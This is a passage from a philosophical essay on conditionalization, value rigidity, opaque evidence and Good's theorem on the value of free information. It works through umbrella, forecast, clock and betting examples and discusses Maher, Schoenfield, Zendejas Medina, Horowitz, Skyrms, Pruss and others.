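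If she knows that all five hold, the expected utility of d′ is at least as high as that of d. Let q be the credences she would have after d, and q′ those she would have after d′. By (iii), q and q′ carry the same information about the states, and by (i), q′ is the correct response to it by her present lights. She will choose the best act according to q′ after d′, and the best act according to q after d. By her present lights, the choice after d can't be better than the choice after d′ and may be worse.

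Maher illustrates this with a coin toss on which the agent can win $1 or lose $2. A free drug would make her certain of the result, but it is equally likely to make her certain of heads or of tails, regardless of how the coin lands. She will bet only if she takes the drug, and her expected return would then be −$0.50. All five conditions hold, and she should not take the drug. Brown's theorem doesn't cover this case, because he assumes that the agent knows which credences she would adopt on learning each proposition. Here she would learn only that she had taken the drug, and she might become certain of either result.

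In another example, the agent has no doubt that a superior being will grant her eternal bliss if and only if she is certain that pigs can fly. A drug would make her certain that they can. All she would learn by taking the drug is that she has taken it, and conditionalizing on that would leave her credence in flying pigs close to zero. But she has an excellent reason to take the drug, and so to violate conditionalization. The theorem doesn't apply because condition (ii) fails. The drug affects her utility directly through what it makes her believe, not through her later choices.

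Value rigidity doesn't rule this case out. Let E be the proposition that she takes the drug. She is certain to learn E if it is true, so k is 1 and the condition holds for all of her acts. Value rigidity compares worlds where she learns E with worlds where E is true and she doesn't learn it, but the reward depends on how she responds to E. Any argument from expected utility to conditionalization must therefore also assume that credences matter only through the choices they lead to. Brown assumes this when he defines the utility of a rule by the utility of the act it selects. Maher states it as part of condition (ii), which is in another respect more permissive than value rigidity, since it allows information to be useful for later decisions.

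Condition (iii) can fail as well. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.9 that a man named Persi knows how the coin will land, but knows that she would be certain of whatever he told her. Her expected return from asking him and betting accordingly is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. She should ask him, even though she will end up more confident than she now thinks she should be. The overconfidence doesn't increase her expected return, since she would place the same bet with a credence of 0.9, but she can't get Persi's information without it.

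Maher's account of learning excludes opaque evidence. An agent thinks that she would learn E and nothing else in moving to q if p(H | R_q) = p(H | E) for every H. Since H can be R_q itself, this makes her certain that she will move to q if E is true. Maher sees no need for a more objective notion of learning. If there were one, he argues, someone could presumably learn E without believing that she had, and it would not be plausible to require her to conditionalize on E. Externalists think that this can happen, and most of them do require her to conditionalize on E.

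### Conditioning on having learned E

The same dispute arises when accuracy replaces utility. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that conditionalization maximizes expected accuracy, where the accuracy of a credence function is its closeness to the truth. Their accuracy measures are strictly proper, which means that expected accuracy, calculated with a given probability function, is higher for that function than for any alternative. Their proof is almost the same as Brown's, with credence functions in the role of acts.

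Schoenfield shows that Greaves and Wallace's theorem holds only for transparent evidence. In general, the rule that maximizes expected accuracy is to respond to learning E by conditionalizing on L, the proposition that one has learned E, which gives the credences p(· | L). The propositions an agent might learn don't always form a partition, but the corresponding learning events do, because exactly one proposition is the strongest one she learns. The mathematics of the theorem applies to any partition, so it applies to this one.

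We can see the difference in the demon case. We measure the accuracy of a credence x that the hand is real by 1 − (1 − x)² if it is real and by 1 − x² if it isn't. When the demon deceives the agent, she learns only that she has the experience of a hand. Conditionalizing on the experience gives her a credence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.19, while conditionalizing on L, the proposition that she learned this and nothing stronger, gives her a credence of 0 and an accuracy of 1. The two rules give the same credence in all other worlds. Since the demon has a probability of 0.05, her expected accuracy is 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.0405 higher if she conditionalizes on L.

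The practical result is similar. As before, reaching for a glass is worth 10 if the hand is real and 0 otherwise. Suppose waiting is worth 5. Given the experience, reaching is worth 9, so an agent who conditionalizes on the experience will reach. But she acts on this evidence only when there is a demon, and then she gets 0 instead of 5. Conditionalizing on L is therefore better by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. Matthias Hild had already found in 1998 that if evidence can be opaque, the policy that protects an agent against a guaranteed loss over time is also to conditionalize on L.

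The problem also arises without demons. In one of Schoenfield's examples, someone is about to turn on the radio and might learn that it is raining in Singapore. It could be raining there without her learning it. The same problem arises if we say she learns that the radio is reporting rain, since the report could go out while she hears only static. If we say she learns that she has an experience as of hearing the report, she might still miss some feature of the experience, such as the newsreader's accent or a slight pause. Small children also seem to learn about the weather before they can think about their own experiences. To guarantee transparency in this way, a rational agent would have to be certain in advance that she will learn only propositions about her own experience, and that she will learn every such proposition that is true.

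Schoenfield defends a conditional claim, that if rational updating rules are the ones that maximize expected accuracy, then agents should conditionalize on L. If they should, anyone who learns E must become certain that she has learned it. An externalist must either find a mistake in this argument or give up externalism.

### Sticking to the plan for E

Zendejas Medina locates the mistake in the step from plan to action. That step can't be valid for every plan, because the best plan of all is to believe exactly the truths in each world, and no one is irrational for failing to carry it out. A theory of plan coherence must therefore specify which plans a rational agent has to carry out. He compares two principles. Epistemic admissibility requires an agent who learns E to carry out the best plan for E, while auto-epistemic admissibility requires her to carry out the best plan for L. The two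 are equivalent when evidence is transparent, which he thinks is why people have overlooked the difference. The arguments for conditionalizing on L assume the auto-epistemic principle.

He argues against it with an example from poker. Before the next card, a player rightly judges that she should raise if she has the best hand. She does have it, but she can't see the other hands, and the betting suggests that hers is weaker. She isn't required to raise, because she hasn't learned that the condition of her plan is met. Likewise, the demon's victim has learned that she has the experience, but not that this is all she has learned, so she can't be required to act on a plan for L.

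Zendejas Medina derives epistemic admissibility from two principles of practical reasoning. According to Irrelevance, an agent's preferences between plans for a proposition stay the same if her evidence doesn't rule out any worlds where the proposition is true. According to Implementation, she will carry out a plan if her evidence entails its condition and she prefers it to every other plan with that condition that she could carry out. Learning E rules out no worlds where E is true, so her favourite plan for E remains her favourite, and since her evidence entails E, she carries that plan out. The same reasoning doesn't work for L, because opaque evidence doesn't entail L.

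He also needs a way to evaluate plans for E. He assumes that an agent can compare any two plans with the same condition, that any such plan is at least as good as itself, and that she ranks complete plans, which cover every possibility, by expected utility. His main assumption is a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. If one act is at least as good as another in each cell of a partition, then the complete plan made up of the better acts is at least as good as the one made up of the others. Now take plans to do a if E and to do b if E, and complete both with the same act for the case where E is false. The two complete plans differ only where E is true. If the agent weakly prefers a for E, it follows that

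Σ p(w | E) · a(w) ≥ Σ p(w | E) · b(w),

where a(w) is the utility of doing a in w. For acts that are no evidence about the state of the world, these sums are U(a | E) and U(b | E).

Epistemic admissibility gives a short practical argument for conditionalization. Suppose that on learning E the agent adopts a credence in H other than p(H | E), and offer her a bet on H priced at exactly her new credence. The bet is fair by her new credences, so she may accept or decline it. But before she learned E, the bet's value to her given E was p(H | E) − p_new(H), which isn't zero, so she strictly preferred one plan for E, accepting or declining, to the other. Epistemic admissibility requires her to carry out the plan she preferred, which contradicts her being free to do either. Her new credence must therefore be p(H | E), whether or not the evidence is transparent.

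Zendejas Medina doesn't assume value rigidity. The sums above include worlds where E is true and the agent doesn't learn it, but he allows her acts to have different utilities with and without L, so the two rankings can conflict. The demon's victim should reach for the glass because reaching is the best plan for having the experience, even though, by her earlier judgment, she would always do better to wait in the worlds where the experience is all she learns. If value rigidity held, the rankings would not conflict, and externalists and their opponents would agree on what she should do.

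He supports the plan-coherence requirement with a short dialogue. Someone who thought yesterday that a raincoat was the better plan for rain appears with an umbrella, and explains that she has since learned that it is raining. This is bizarre, because the fact that it is raining can't be a reason to revise a plan for rain. But the same kind of explanation can make sense in the case of the reader who planned to read the crime novel if the butler did it. Given that the butler did it, the novel was worth 8.8 to her and the biography 7. She then learns from the summary that the butler did it and picks up the biography, and it makes perfect sense for her to explain the switch by what she learned.

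One can defend Irrelevance with Schwarz's diagnosis that she has also learned that she knows the plot. This rules out the worlds where the butler did it and she is still in suspense, so she no longer has to follow her old plan. But most people notice when they learn something. If their evidence is E and L together, they have to stick to their plan for E and L. To argue that they should do what was best given E alone, we need value rigidity or another assumption that has the same effect.

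Zendejas Medina admits that he has no argument against someone who doubts that rationality requires sticking to any plan. He relies on the intuitive appeal of sticking to a plan when one has learned exactly its condition. Someone who planned to sell her lottery ticket for $100 may change her mind if she learns, along with the offer, that it is the winning ticket. But a sceptic could reject Irrelevance even when the planner has learned nothing extra. Maher makes a similar point against an argument by Colin Howson. Someone who accepts "if A then B" and then learns A doesn't have to accept B, because she can give up the conditional instead.

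Another worry is that real agents may never face the choice in the practical argument, where the only options are to bet or not to bet. Zendejas Medina borrows Lewis's answer to the same objection, which is that the bet reveals a conflict in the agent's preferences that exists whether or not anyone offers her the bet. He also accepts that the demon's victim can't tell which plan her evidence requires her to carry out, but externalists typically deny that norms of rationality must always give that kind of guidance.

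### Plans and dispositions

Horowitz thinks the trouble starts with describing conditionalization as a plan. It is natural to judge a plan from the point of view of the person making it, by its results when she carries it out. For a plan about what to believe, good results are accurate beliefs. But she can carry out a plan for E only if she has learned E, so this standard favours p(H | L) over p(H | E). Horowitz argues that conditioning on L isn't enough, because the agent carries out the plan only if she also adopts the planned belief.

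In her example, Horowitz is buying a pet and can make her choice match your beliefs. She buys a red salamander if you believe she will, a spotted one if you believe that, and tosses a coin if you are undecided. You then learn that the pet is a salamander. The rational response seems to be a credence of one half that it is red and one half that it is spotted. But if you became certain that it was red, you would be right.

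With the accuracy measure from the demon case, a credence of 0.5 in red scores 0.75 whichever salamander she buys. Full belief in red scores 1, because she will then buy the red one. Greaves and Wallace's method keeps the probability of each colour at one half, whatever you come to believe, so full belief has an expected score of 0.5, which is lower than 0.75. The formula for U(a | E) takes the act into account, and if the act is adopting a belief, full belief in red scores higher even before we consider L. Value rigidity does not prevent this. For example, the condition holds if you are certain to learn that the pet is a salamander whenever it is one, and full belief still scores higher.

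Horowitz adds the further step that if we judge the plan as a rational response to evidence, we should also suppose that the response is rational. This would prevent an agent from taking seriously any evidence that she has reasoned badly. For example, a pilot who correctly works out that she has enough fuel could not then take seriously her discovery that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her judgement. Each step moves further from conditionalization, and the later ones seem to recommend irrational beliefs, so Horowitz blames the way we evaluate plans rather than conditionalization.

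In earlier work, Schoenfield distinguished the best plan to make from the best plan to follow. Someone who is always late might plan to leave at ten so that she is out the door by half past. On this view, conditionalization can be a good plan to follow and a bad one to make. Horowitz replies that it is neither, but is a good disposition to have. One possible reason for treating dispositions differently from plans is that an agent has a disposition even if nothing ever triggers it, so there is less pressure to judge it only by what happens when she acts on it.

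### Gallow on fallibility and value

Dmitri Gallow also argues for a disposition, in a 2021 paper that Zendejas Medina discusses. Gallow evaluates an updating policy by the expected accuracy of adopting it, allowing for the possibility that the agent fails to follow it correctly. The best policy by this standard lets an agent remain uncertain about what she has learned, and it differs from both conditionalizing on E and conditionalizing on L. But if she is sure she will follow the policy correctly, it becomes conditionalizing on L. Zendejas Medina objects that an ideal agent could then never be uncertain of her evidence. On his own view she can be, simply because her evidence may not settle what her evidence is.

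Elsewhere, Gallow has defended the view that learning rationally changes how one values accuracy. On a simple version of this idea, an agent who learns E stops caring how accurate she would be in worlds where E is false. She keeps her old credences as weights and looks for the credence function c that maximizes

Σ p(w) · A(c, w),

where A(c, w) is the accuracy of c in w and the sum runs only over worlds where E is true. Dividing by p(E) turns the weights into p(w | E) without changing which function comes out best. If the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, the best function is p(· | E), so she conditionalizes on E.

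This argument doesn't rely on an earlier plan, so it doesn't have to get from a plan for E to an action that requires L. It also doesn't matter whether she learns E in every world that the sum includes. But the argument does need a reason why learning E should make her indifferent to accuracy in the other worlds. If the reason is that she now considers those worlds impossible, she is already relying on the new credences that the argument was meant to justify.

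## Why the condition excludes information that helps later decisions

Someone who bets on tomorrow's weather can only wait to see whether she wins, but most acts are followed by more choices. Someone who accepts a job or boards a train will make those later choices better if she has learned something useful, E, by then. So if E is true, the earlier act is worth more to her when she has learned E, and value rigidity fails. This is also why free information is worth having, which is the subject of Good's theorem.

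### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967, in a three-page note called *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer was attacking the logical view of probability, which holds that a hypothesis has a probability relative to each body of evidence, and that none of these probabilities is more correct than the others. Suppose we want to bet on a horse, Eclipse. We can work out his chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride him, or from that fact and everything else we know about the race. Anyone would rather use the larger body of evidence, but Ayer thought the logical view couldn't explain why.

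Good argues that an agent who will use new evidence properly can't expect to do worse by having it. The same holds for facts she already has, because consulting her own records is also a kind of observation.

Take a simpler umbrella case, with only two kinds of weather. The agent's credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.3. An umbrella will yield 6 if it rains and 7 if it is dry, while going without one will yield 0 and 10. She may see an accurate forecast before she decides. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, uses a similar case to show that evidence adds to the plans an agent can carry out. Without a forecast, she can only take the umbrella or leave it. With one, she has four plans:

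| Plan | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it whatever the forecast | 6 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Leave it whatever the forecast | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Take it on a forecast of rain, otherwise leave it | 6 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Leave it on a forecast of rain, otherwise take it | 0 | 7 | 4.9 |

Without the forecast, her best plan is to leave the umbrella at home, which is worth 7. Her best plan with the forecast is worth 8.8, so before she sees it, the forecast is worth 1.8 to her.

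The general proof takes only a few lines. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. If the agent chooses without learning the answer, the best she can get is the maximum of the averages,

max_b Σ p(Eᵢ) · U(b | Eᵢ),

where b ranges over the available acts. If she learns the answer and then chooses, she can expect the average of the maxima,

Σ p(Eᵢ) · max_b U(b | Eᵢ).

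Now take any act c. For each answer Eᵢ, the best act given Eᵢ is at least as good as c given Eᵢ. Multiplying by p(Eᵢ) and adding up over the answers, we find that the average of the maxima is at least Σ p(Eᵢ) · U(c | Eᵢ). Since this is true of every act c, it is true of the one she would choose without the information. The average of the maxima is therefore at least the maximum of the averages. (One sentence of *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* has this inequality the wrong way round, although the rest of the post relies on the right version.)

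Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare choosing an act to choosing a tax regime. A government wants to maximize the total net income of the United States and is looking for the best regime to apply to the whole country. It could instead give each state the regime that is best for that state. No state's total income would then be lower than under the uniform regime, so the country's wouldn't be either. The states correspond to the possible answers, and the uniform regime to an act chosen in ignorance.

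The gain can be zero, but according to Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, it is positive unless some act is best whichever answer is true. Torsell says it is positive unless every answer makes the same set of acts best, which is slightly wrong because it ignores ties. Suppose two acts tie if it rains and only one of them is best if it is dry. The agent can choose that one without looking and lose nothing, so the gain is zero even though the sets of best acts differ.

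Skyrms draws the theorem as a graph, which we can reproduce with numbers. If r is the agent's credence in rain, taking the umbrella is worth 7 − r and leaving it is worth 10 − 10r, so she should take it when r is above 1/3. The value of her best act is the higher of these two lines. It starts at 10 when she is sure of dry weather, falls steeply until r is 1/3, and then falls gently to 6 when she is sure of rain. A straight line joining the two ends lies above this bent line. At r = 0.3 the straight line is at 8.8 and the bent line is at 7, and the gap of 1.8 is the value of the forecast.

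The graph also covers less reliable forecasts. Suppose a forecast of rain would raise her credence in rain to 0.6 and a forecast of dry weather would lower it to 0.1. For these to average out at 0.3, the forecast of rain must have a probability of 0.4. She would then expect 0.4 × 6.4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.96, a gain of 0.96. Such a forecast will sometimes mislead her, and on those days she would have done better without it. As Neth stresses, Good claims only that she can't foresee being worse off.

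Others anticipated Good's result. Savage proved a version of it in 1954, Skyrms found another in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell adds a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

### What the proof takes for granted

Skyrms points out that Good uses the same symbols for acts and states before and after the experiment. This assumes that the experiment doesn't alter the state in any relevant way and that the later acts have the same consequences as the earlier ones. He illustrates a violation with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Costello keeps assuring Abbott that it is dry, but he is sure because he has already lit it, so the match is useless when they need it.

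For cases where the state and the act leave the consequence to chance, Skyrms gives two conditions under which the theorem still holds. If K is a state, C a consequence and e the result of the experiment, they are

U(C ∧ a ∧ K ∧ e) = U(C ∧ a ∧ K)

and

p(C | a ∧ K ∧ e) = p(C | a ∧ K).

The equation for utilities is one way to state precisely that information is free. The equation for probabilities requires that the agent learn from the result only which state she is in, and that her expectations about what her act will lead to in that state stay the same. Skyrms thinks this is true whenever she has described the states properly. Ye's requirement that the cost be negligible is similar to Bradley and Steele's requirement that evidence be free, and it covers every decision the agent will face.

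Information can still change what she does. An umbrella yields 6 in the rain whether or not she has seen a forecast, but the forecast can change whether she is carrying one. In Good's proof, the yield of each final act is fixed, and the whole gain comes from the change in which act she chooses.

She must also be certain that she will conditionalize and then choose the best act. In another of Skyrms's examples, a prisoner firmly believes that his captor, Khan, is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of the experimental result. In the umbrella case, this prisoner would follow the fourth plan in the table, worth 4.9, so he should refuse to look at the forecast. The same goes for a compulsive loser, who conditionalizes correctly but then picks the worst act.

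Neth argues that nobody should be completely certain that they will conditionalize, if only because a stroke might prevent it, and that an agent who maximizes expected utility must therefore sometimes refuse free and relevant information. Refusing is right only if the doubt is large enough. If the agent has credence m that she would react to the forecast in the perverse way, seeing it is worth 8.8 − 3.9m, which is below 7 only if m is above about 0.46. Where the possible gain is smaller or a mistake would do more harm, a smaller doubt is enough to justify refusing.

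Skyrms shows that the theorem holds even if the agent learns no proposition and a glimpse or a hunch merely shifts her credences, provided that her present credences defer to the new ones as Reflection requires. Maher's theorem also uses this principle. Ulysses violates Reflection when he approaches the sirens, because he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless but doesn't take this as a sign that they are.

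The act of learning can also be bad news. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, an agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if it foresaw that the agent would look, and $2 in the white box if it foresaw that she wouldn't. The other box is empty, and the agent gives each prediction a credence of one half. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which by her present credences is worth only $0.50. The weather is irrelevant to what the boxes contain, so it is the act of looking that changes her choice. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, calls such acts of learning symptomatic, because they are evidence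 about states they don't cause. Causal and evidential decision theory can both forbid them.

### From a later choice to an earlier act

Suppose now that the agent does a today and will choose again tomorrow. Write U(a, b | E) for the expected utility of doing a today and b tomorrow, with each state she can't influence weighted by its credence given E. We need this notation because she may be certain that she won't make some choices, such as carrying an umbrella when she has heard nothing about rain, and we can't condition on those. The argument has five assumptions:

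- The same acts will be open to her tomorrow whether or not she learns E.
- If she learns E, she will conditionalize on it and choose the act that is best given E. Call this act b_E.
- If she doesn't learn the answer, she will choose the same act, b₀, whatever the answer is.
- Learning E is not otherwise correlated with gains or losses. For any a and b, U(a, b | E ∧ L) = U(a, b | E ∧ ¬L).
- Given a and E, she may or may not learn E, so k is strictly between 0 and 1.

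If she learns E, doing a leads to b_E, and if she doesn't, it leads to b₀. Because learning has no other effect on the utilities, we can evaluate both courses of action given E alone:

U(a | E ∧ L) = U(a, b_E | E) ≥ U(a, b₀ | E) = U(a | E ∧ ¬L).

The inequality in the middle holds because b_E is the best later act given E. It is strict whenever b₀ isn't also best given E, that is, whenever ignorance would lead her to a worse choice. When it is strict, U(a | E) is lower than U(a | E ∧ L), because U(a | E) averages the two cases and k is below 1, so value rigidity fails.

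The assumption that learning isn't otherwise correlated with gains or losses is value rigidity applied to whole courses of action. If tea today and an umbrella tomorrow are worth 7 in the rain, they are worth 7 whether or not the agent knew about the rain. Value rigidity fails for the first step alone because learning changes what the second step will be. Without the assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow, because learning might come with a loss that cancels the gain.

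### Tea, coffee and the forecast

In an extended version of the umbrella case, the agent also chooses a drink at breakfast today. Tea adds 1 to her utility and coffee adds 0. Tomorrow she will decide whether to take the umbrella. She has a 0.5 probability of seeing the accurate forecast before then, regardless of the weather and her choice of drink. If she sees no forecast, her credence in rain stays at 0.3 and she goes without the umbrella.

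| | True | True and learned | True but not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, rain | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Coffee, rain | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Tea, dry | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Coffee, dry | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Given rain alone, tea is worth 4, which is 1 for the drink plus an average of 3 for tomorrow, since she is equally likely to have the umbrella (6) or not (0). Given rain and the forecast, she is sure to have the umbrella, so tea is worth 7. In dry weather she leaves the umbrella at home with or without a forecast, so the forecast doesn't change the figures.

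The forecast in this example doesn't indicate how hard it will rain, and the agent neither enjoys nor dislikes hearing it. It has no effect on the taste of the tea. Value rigidity fails by 3 units for tea only because she can use the forecast tomorrow. (It fails by the same amount for coffee, so tea is still better by 1.)

If the probability of seeing the forecast is k, tea is worth 1 + 6k given rain, which is 6.4 at k = 0.9 and 6.94 at k = 0.99. The failure of value rigidity shrinks as k rises because it measures what she still stands to lose by missing the forecast. The information is no less useful, since a chance k of seeing the forecast is worth 1.8k in advance, which rises with k.

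We can make this exact. Suppose that k is the same for every possible answer, and let G be the gain in Good's theorem for the later decision, which here is 1.8. If Lᵢ is the event of learning the answer Eᵢ, then

Σ p(Eᵢ) · [U(a | Eᵢ ∧ Lᵢ) − U(a | Eᵢ)] = (1 − k) · G.

For each answer, the bracket is (1 − k) times the difference in utility between the best later act given that answer and the act she would choose without knowing the answer. Averaging these differences over the answers gives the average of the maxima minus the maximum of the averages, which is G. For tea, the left side is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.9, and the right side is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. No bracket can be negative, so they add up to zero only if each is zero. Value rigidity therefore holds for every answer only if she is certain to learn the true one or would gain nothing from learning it.

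### Which answers cause the failure

The condition failed for rain but not for dry weather because going without an umbrella, as she would without the information, is right when it is dry. In Neth's main example, it fails for both answers. Two horses, A and B, are equally likely to win tomorrow's race. A bet on either wins $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, so without information the agent should not bet. But A has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains and B has a 3/4 chance if the sun shines, and rain and sunshine are equally likely. After an accurate weather report, she can make a bet with an expected value of $0.25. Suppose she has only an even chance of hearing the report. Then anything she does beforehand is worth $0.125 more given that it rains and she hears the report than given only that it rains, and the same is true of sunshine. The condition fails for both answers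 because each one makes some bet better than not betting, which is what she would choose without the report.

What she infers from not seeing the forecast can also matter. Suppose that in the breakfast case she would see the forecast with probability 0.5 if rain is coming and 0.6 if it will be dry. Not seeing it is then slight evidence of rain. It raises her credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.15 / 0.43, or about 0.35, which is just above the threshold of 1/3, so she takes the umbrella. Value rigidity now fails given dry weather instead of given rain. It holds given rain because she has the umbrella either way, but in dry weather tea is worth 11 if she has seen the forecast and 8 if she hasn't.

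The condition still fails if she doubts her own reasoning. Let m again be her credence that she would react perversely to a forecast, and let her again have an even chance of seeing it. Given rain, tea is worth 7 − 6m if she sees the forecast and 1 if she doesn't, so the condition fails for rain unless she is certain she would react perversely. Given dry weather and the forecast, tea is worth 11 − 3m instead of 11, so any doubt at all makes the condition fail for dry weather too, where it used to hold.

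If the possible pieces of evidence don't form a partition, learning can lower the value of an earlier act. Ahmed and Salow adapt a case from Timothy Williamson in which someone glances at an unmarked clock. In Ye's simplified version, the hand has four equally likely positions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial, and a glance reveals only that it is at its true position or one of the two next to it. The agent can then bet that the number is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs $0.60 and returns $1 if it wins. Without looking, she should decline both. But if the hand is at 1, her evidence is that it is at 4, 1 or 2. Two of these three are even, so she bets on even and loses $0.60. At every other position, the glance also leads her to buy the losing bet.

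Suppose there is an even chance that she will glance at the clock before deciding about the bets, and let E be the proposition that the hand is at 4, 1 or 2. Given E, she loses $0.60 if she looks and nothing if she doesn't, so the betting is worth −$0.30 to her on average. Given that she has learned exactly E (L), it is worth −$0.60. Whatever she does beforehand is therefore worth less given E and L than given E alone. So value rigidity fails in the opposite direction, and here the condition excludes harmful information.

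The example depends on opaque evidence. If she could tell what her evidence was, she could work out that the hand was at 1, because that is the only position in which she gets this evidence. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that it is natural to think people can always tell what their evidence is, but they reply that Good's theorem was supposed to be a platitude, and it isn't one if it depends on a disputed view of perception. The exclusion argument also depends on a view about evidence, since it assumes that the act she chooses on learning E is a good one in the worlds where she learns E. That assumption is safe when access to a forecast is transparent or merely unreliable, but it is false in the clock case.

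### Performing an experiment and learning its result

Good's theorem is about learning something that is already true. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, considers what happens when the agent has to bring about what she learns. A coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, and she will be able to bet on the next toss, winning $1 on heads and losing $4 on tails. Someone offers to tell her how the previous toss went. Her credence in heads on the next toss is 0.75, so the bet is worth −$0.25 and she should decline. If she hears that the previous toss landed heads, her credence rises to 5/6 and the bet is worth about $0.17. If she hears that it landed tails, she knows the coin is fair and declines. The offer is therefore worth 0.75 × $0.17, or about $0.125.

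In Pruss's variant, she can no longer learn the result of the previous toss, but she can have the coin tossed one extra time and hear that result. This seems like it should be worth just as much. But Good's theorem doesn't directly apply, because it compares knowing a fact with not knowing it, and if she declines the extra toss, there is no result for her not to know.

An experiment that costs nothing can also do damage. In another of Pruss's examples, someone can bet tomorrow that a car has more than 10 gallons of petrol in its tank, and the experiment is to start the car and read the gauge. Starting the engine uses petrol, which makes the bet worse. She would do the same damage if she ran the engine with her eyes shut and learned nothing.

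Pruss shows that we can't exclude such cases just by assuming that each wager has the same expected utility whether or not she performs the experiment. That assumption is too strong, because it fails even when a coin has already landed and the experiment is just to look at it. A bet of a dollar on heads is worth $0.50 if she hasn't looked, but almost $1 if she has looked and chooses it, because she would hardly choose it unless she had seen heads. The natural repair is to compare the wagers given a particular result, but if the world is indeterministic, an experiment that nobody performs has no result.

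Pruss's solution is to treat performing the experiment and learning its result as separate events, and to make three assumptions. First, performing the experiment without learning the result leaves the expected utility of every wager unchanged. Second, given that the experiment has a particular result, learning that result also leaves the expected utility of every wager unchanged. Third, each result is as probable if she learns it as if she doesn't. By Good's theorem, performing the experiment and learning the result is then at least as good as performing it without learning the result. Performing it without learning the result is as good as not performing it, so she should accept the offer.

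The assumption about learning a particular result amounts to value rigidity for wagers, where E is the proposition that she performs the experiment and gets that result. Pruss needs it because learning the result might otherwise carry a penalty, such as a large loss on every wager. So value rigidity for wagers helps prove that the experiment is worth performing, although value rigidity for earlier acts cannot hold if the experiment is both useful and easy to miss.

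Separating the two events also clarifies what E should be. Suppose E is the proposition that the tank holds more than 10 gallons now. The agent can learn this only by starting the engine, so L is evidence that the engine has used some petrol, and value rigidity can fail for tomorrow's bet. If E is instead the proposition that she has started the engine and the gauge then shows more than 10 gallons, E already accounts for the petrol used. The loss affects both sides of the equation equally, so the condition can hold.

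Pruss still worries that his argument requires the agent to be able to perform the experiment without learning the result, which may be impossible. For example, if observation itself makes a quantum system take on a definite state, the system cannot do so unobserved. In that case k is 1 and value rigidity holds automatically, but this is no evidence that the experiment is harmless, because any damage would be present on both sides of the equation, as it was with the petrol. Pruss doesn't know how to state the independence he needs without the missing option, but at even odds he would bet that the problem is merely technical.

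### Terminal and earlier decisions

A terminal decision is one after which the agent makes no further choice that matters to her. In the breakfast case, tomorrow's decision about the umbrella is terminal and today's decision about the drink is not. Ignoring what the drink adds to tomorrow's figures, the condition treats them differently:

| | Given rain | Given rain and the forecast |
|---|---|---|
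| Tomorrow: take the umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Tomorrow: go without it | 0 | 0 |
| Today: tea | 4 | 7 |
| Today: coffee | 3 | 6 |

The forecast is worth 1.8 for tomorrow's decision, even though value rigidity holds for both of tomorrow's acts. The forecast helps her by changing which act she chooses, while the condition compares the utility of each act separately. Requiring value rigidity for terminal decisions therefore doesn't imply that information is useless, but requiring it for today's decision does, because the utility of tea already includes how well she will choose tomorrow.

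A defender of the condition might respond by counting whole courses of action as the agent's options today. Given rain, tea followed by an umbrella is worth 7 and tea without an umbrella is worth 1, whether or not she sees the forecast, so value rigidity holds for both. But she doesn't have to commit to either at breakfast, and doing so would be a mistake. Her best fixed course, tea and no umbrella, has an expected utility of 8. If she has tea and waits to see whether a forecast turns up, her expected utility is 8.9, because she has an even chance of gaining 1.8. If we add this flexible plan to her options, value rigidity fails for it as it did for tea, with values of 4 and 7.

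We also cannot tell whether a decision is terminal by looking only at the act. Suppose that at breakfast she is offered a bet on rain that costs x and returns 1 if it rains. By itself, the bet pays 1 − x in the rain whatever she knows. But she still has to decide about the umbrella, so with coffee the bet is worth 4 − x given rain and 7 − x given rain and the forecast. The same bet therefore satisfies the condition if it is her last decision but violates it if she can use the forecast in a later one.

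This affects arguments for conditionalization, which often rely on bets. Brown and Zendejas Medina both model a single choice, so their models can account for later choices only by including the results of those choices in the utility an act has in each world. Tea would then have a utility of 7 in a rainy world where she has seen the forecast, and 1 in an otherwise similar world where she hasn't. Zendejas Medina's argument allows for this difference. But an argument that assumes value rigidity for every available act doesn't apply to this agent at breakfast, unless she is certain to see the forecast or some correlated loss happens to cancel what she would gain from it.

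## Can a correlated loss cancel the gain?

The argument that value rigidity excludes useful information assumed that learning E doesn't tend to come with some other gain or loss. A defender of the condition can reject this assumption, because the equation compares two averages and doesn't restrict what goes into them. The averages can agree however much knowing E will later help the agent, if the worlds in which she learns E also contain a loss of the same size. This counter-balancing would make value rigidity compatible with information that improves her decisions.

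Zendejas Medina doesn't discuss this objection because his argument doesn't use value rigidity, and the objection seems to have no standard published form. But his distinction between plans for E and plans for L still applies. In a case of counter-balancing, an act is worth the same under both conditions, but for different reasons.

### A bad night

In the breakfast case, tea is worth 1 more than coffee today, and tomorrow the agent will carry an umbrella only if she has heard that it will rain. If it rains, having the umbrella is worth 6 more than not having it. Suppose the radio broadcasts the forecast at four in the morning, so she hears it only if she is lying awake. She has an even chance of a bad night, whatever the weather and whatever she drinks at breakfast, and a bad night lowers her utility by 6.

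| | True | True and learned | True but not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, rain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee, rain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tea, dry | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Coffee, dry | 7 | 4 | 10 |

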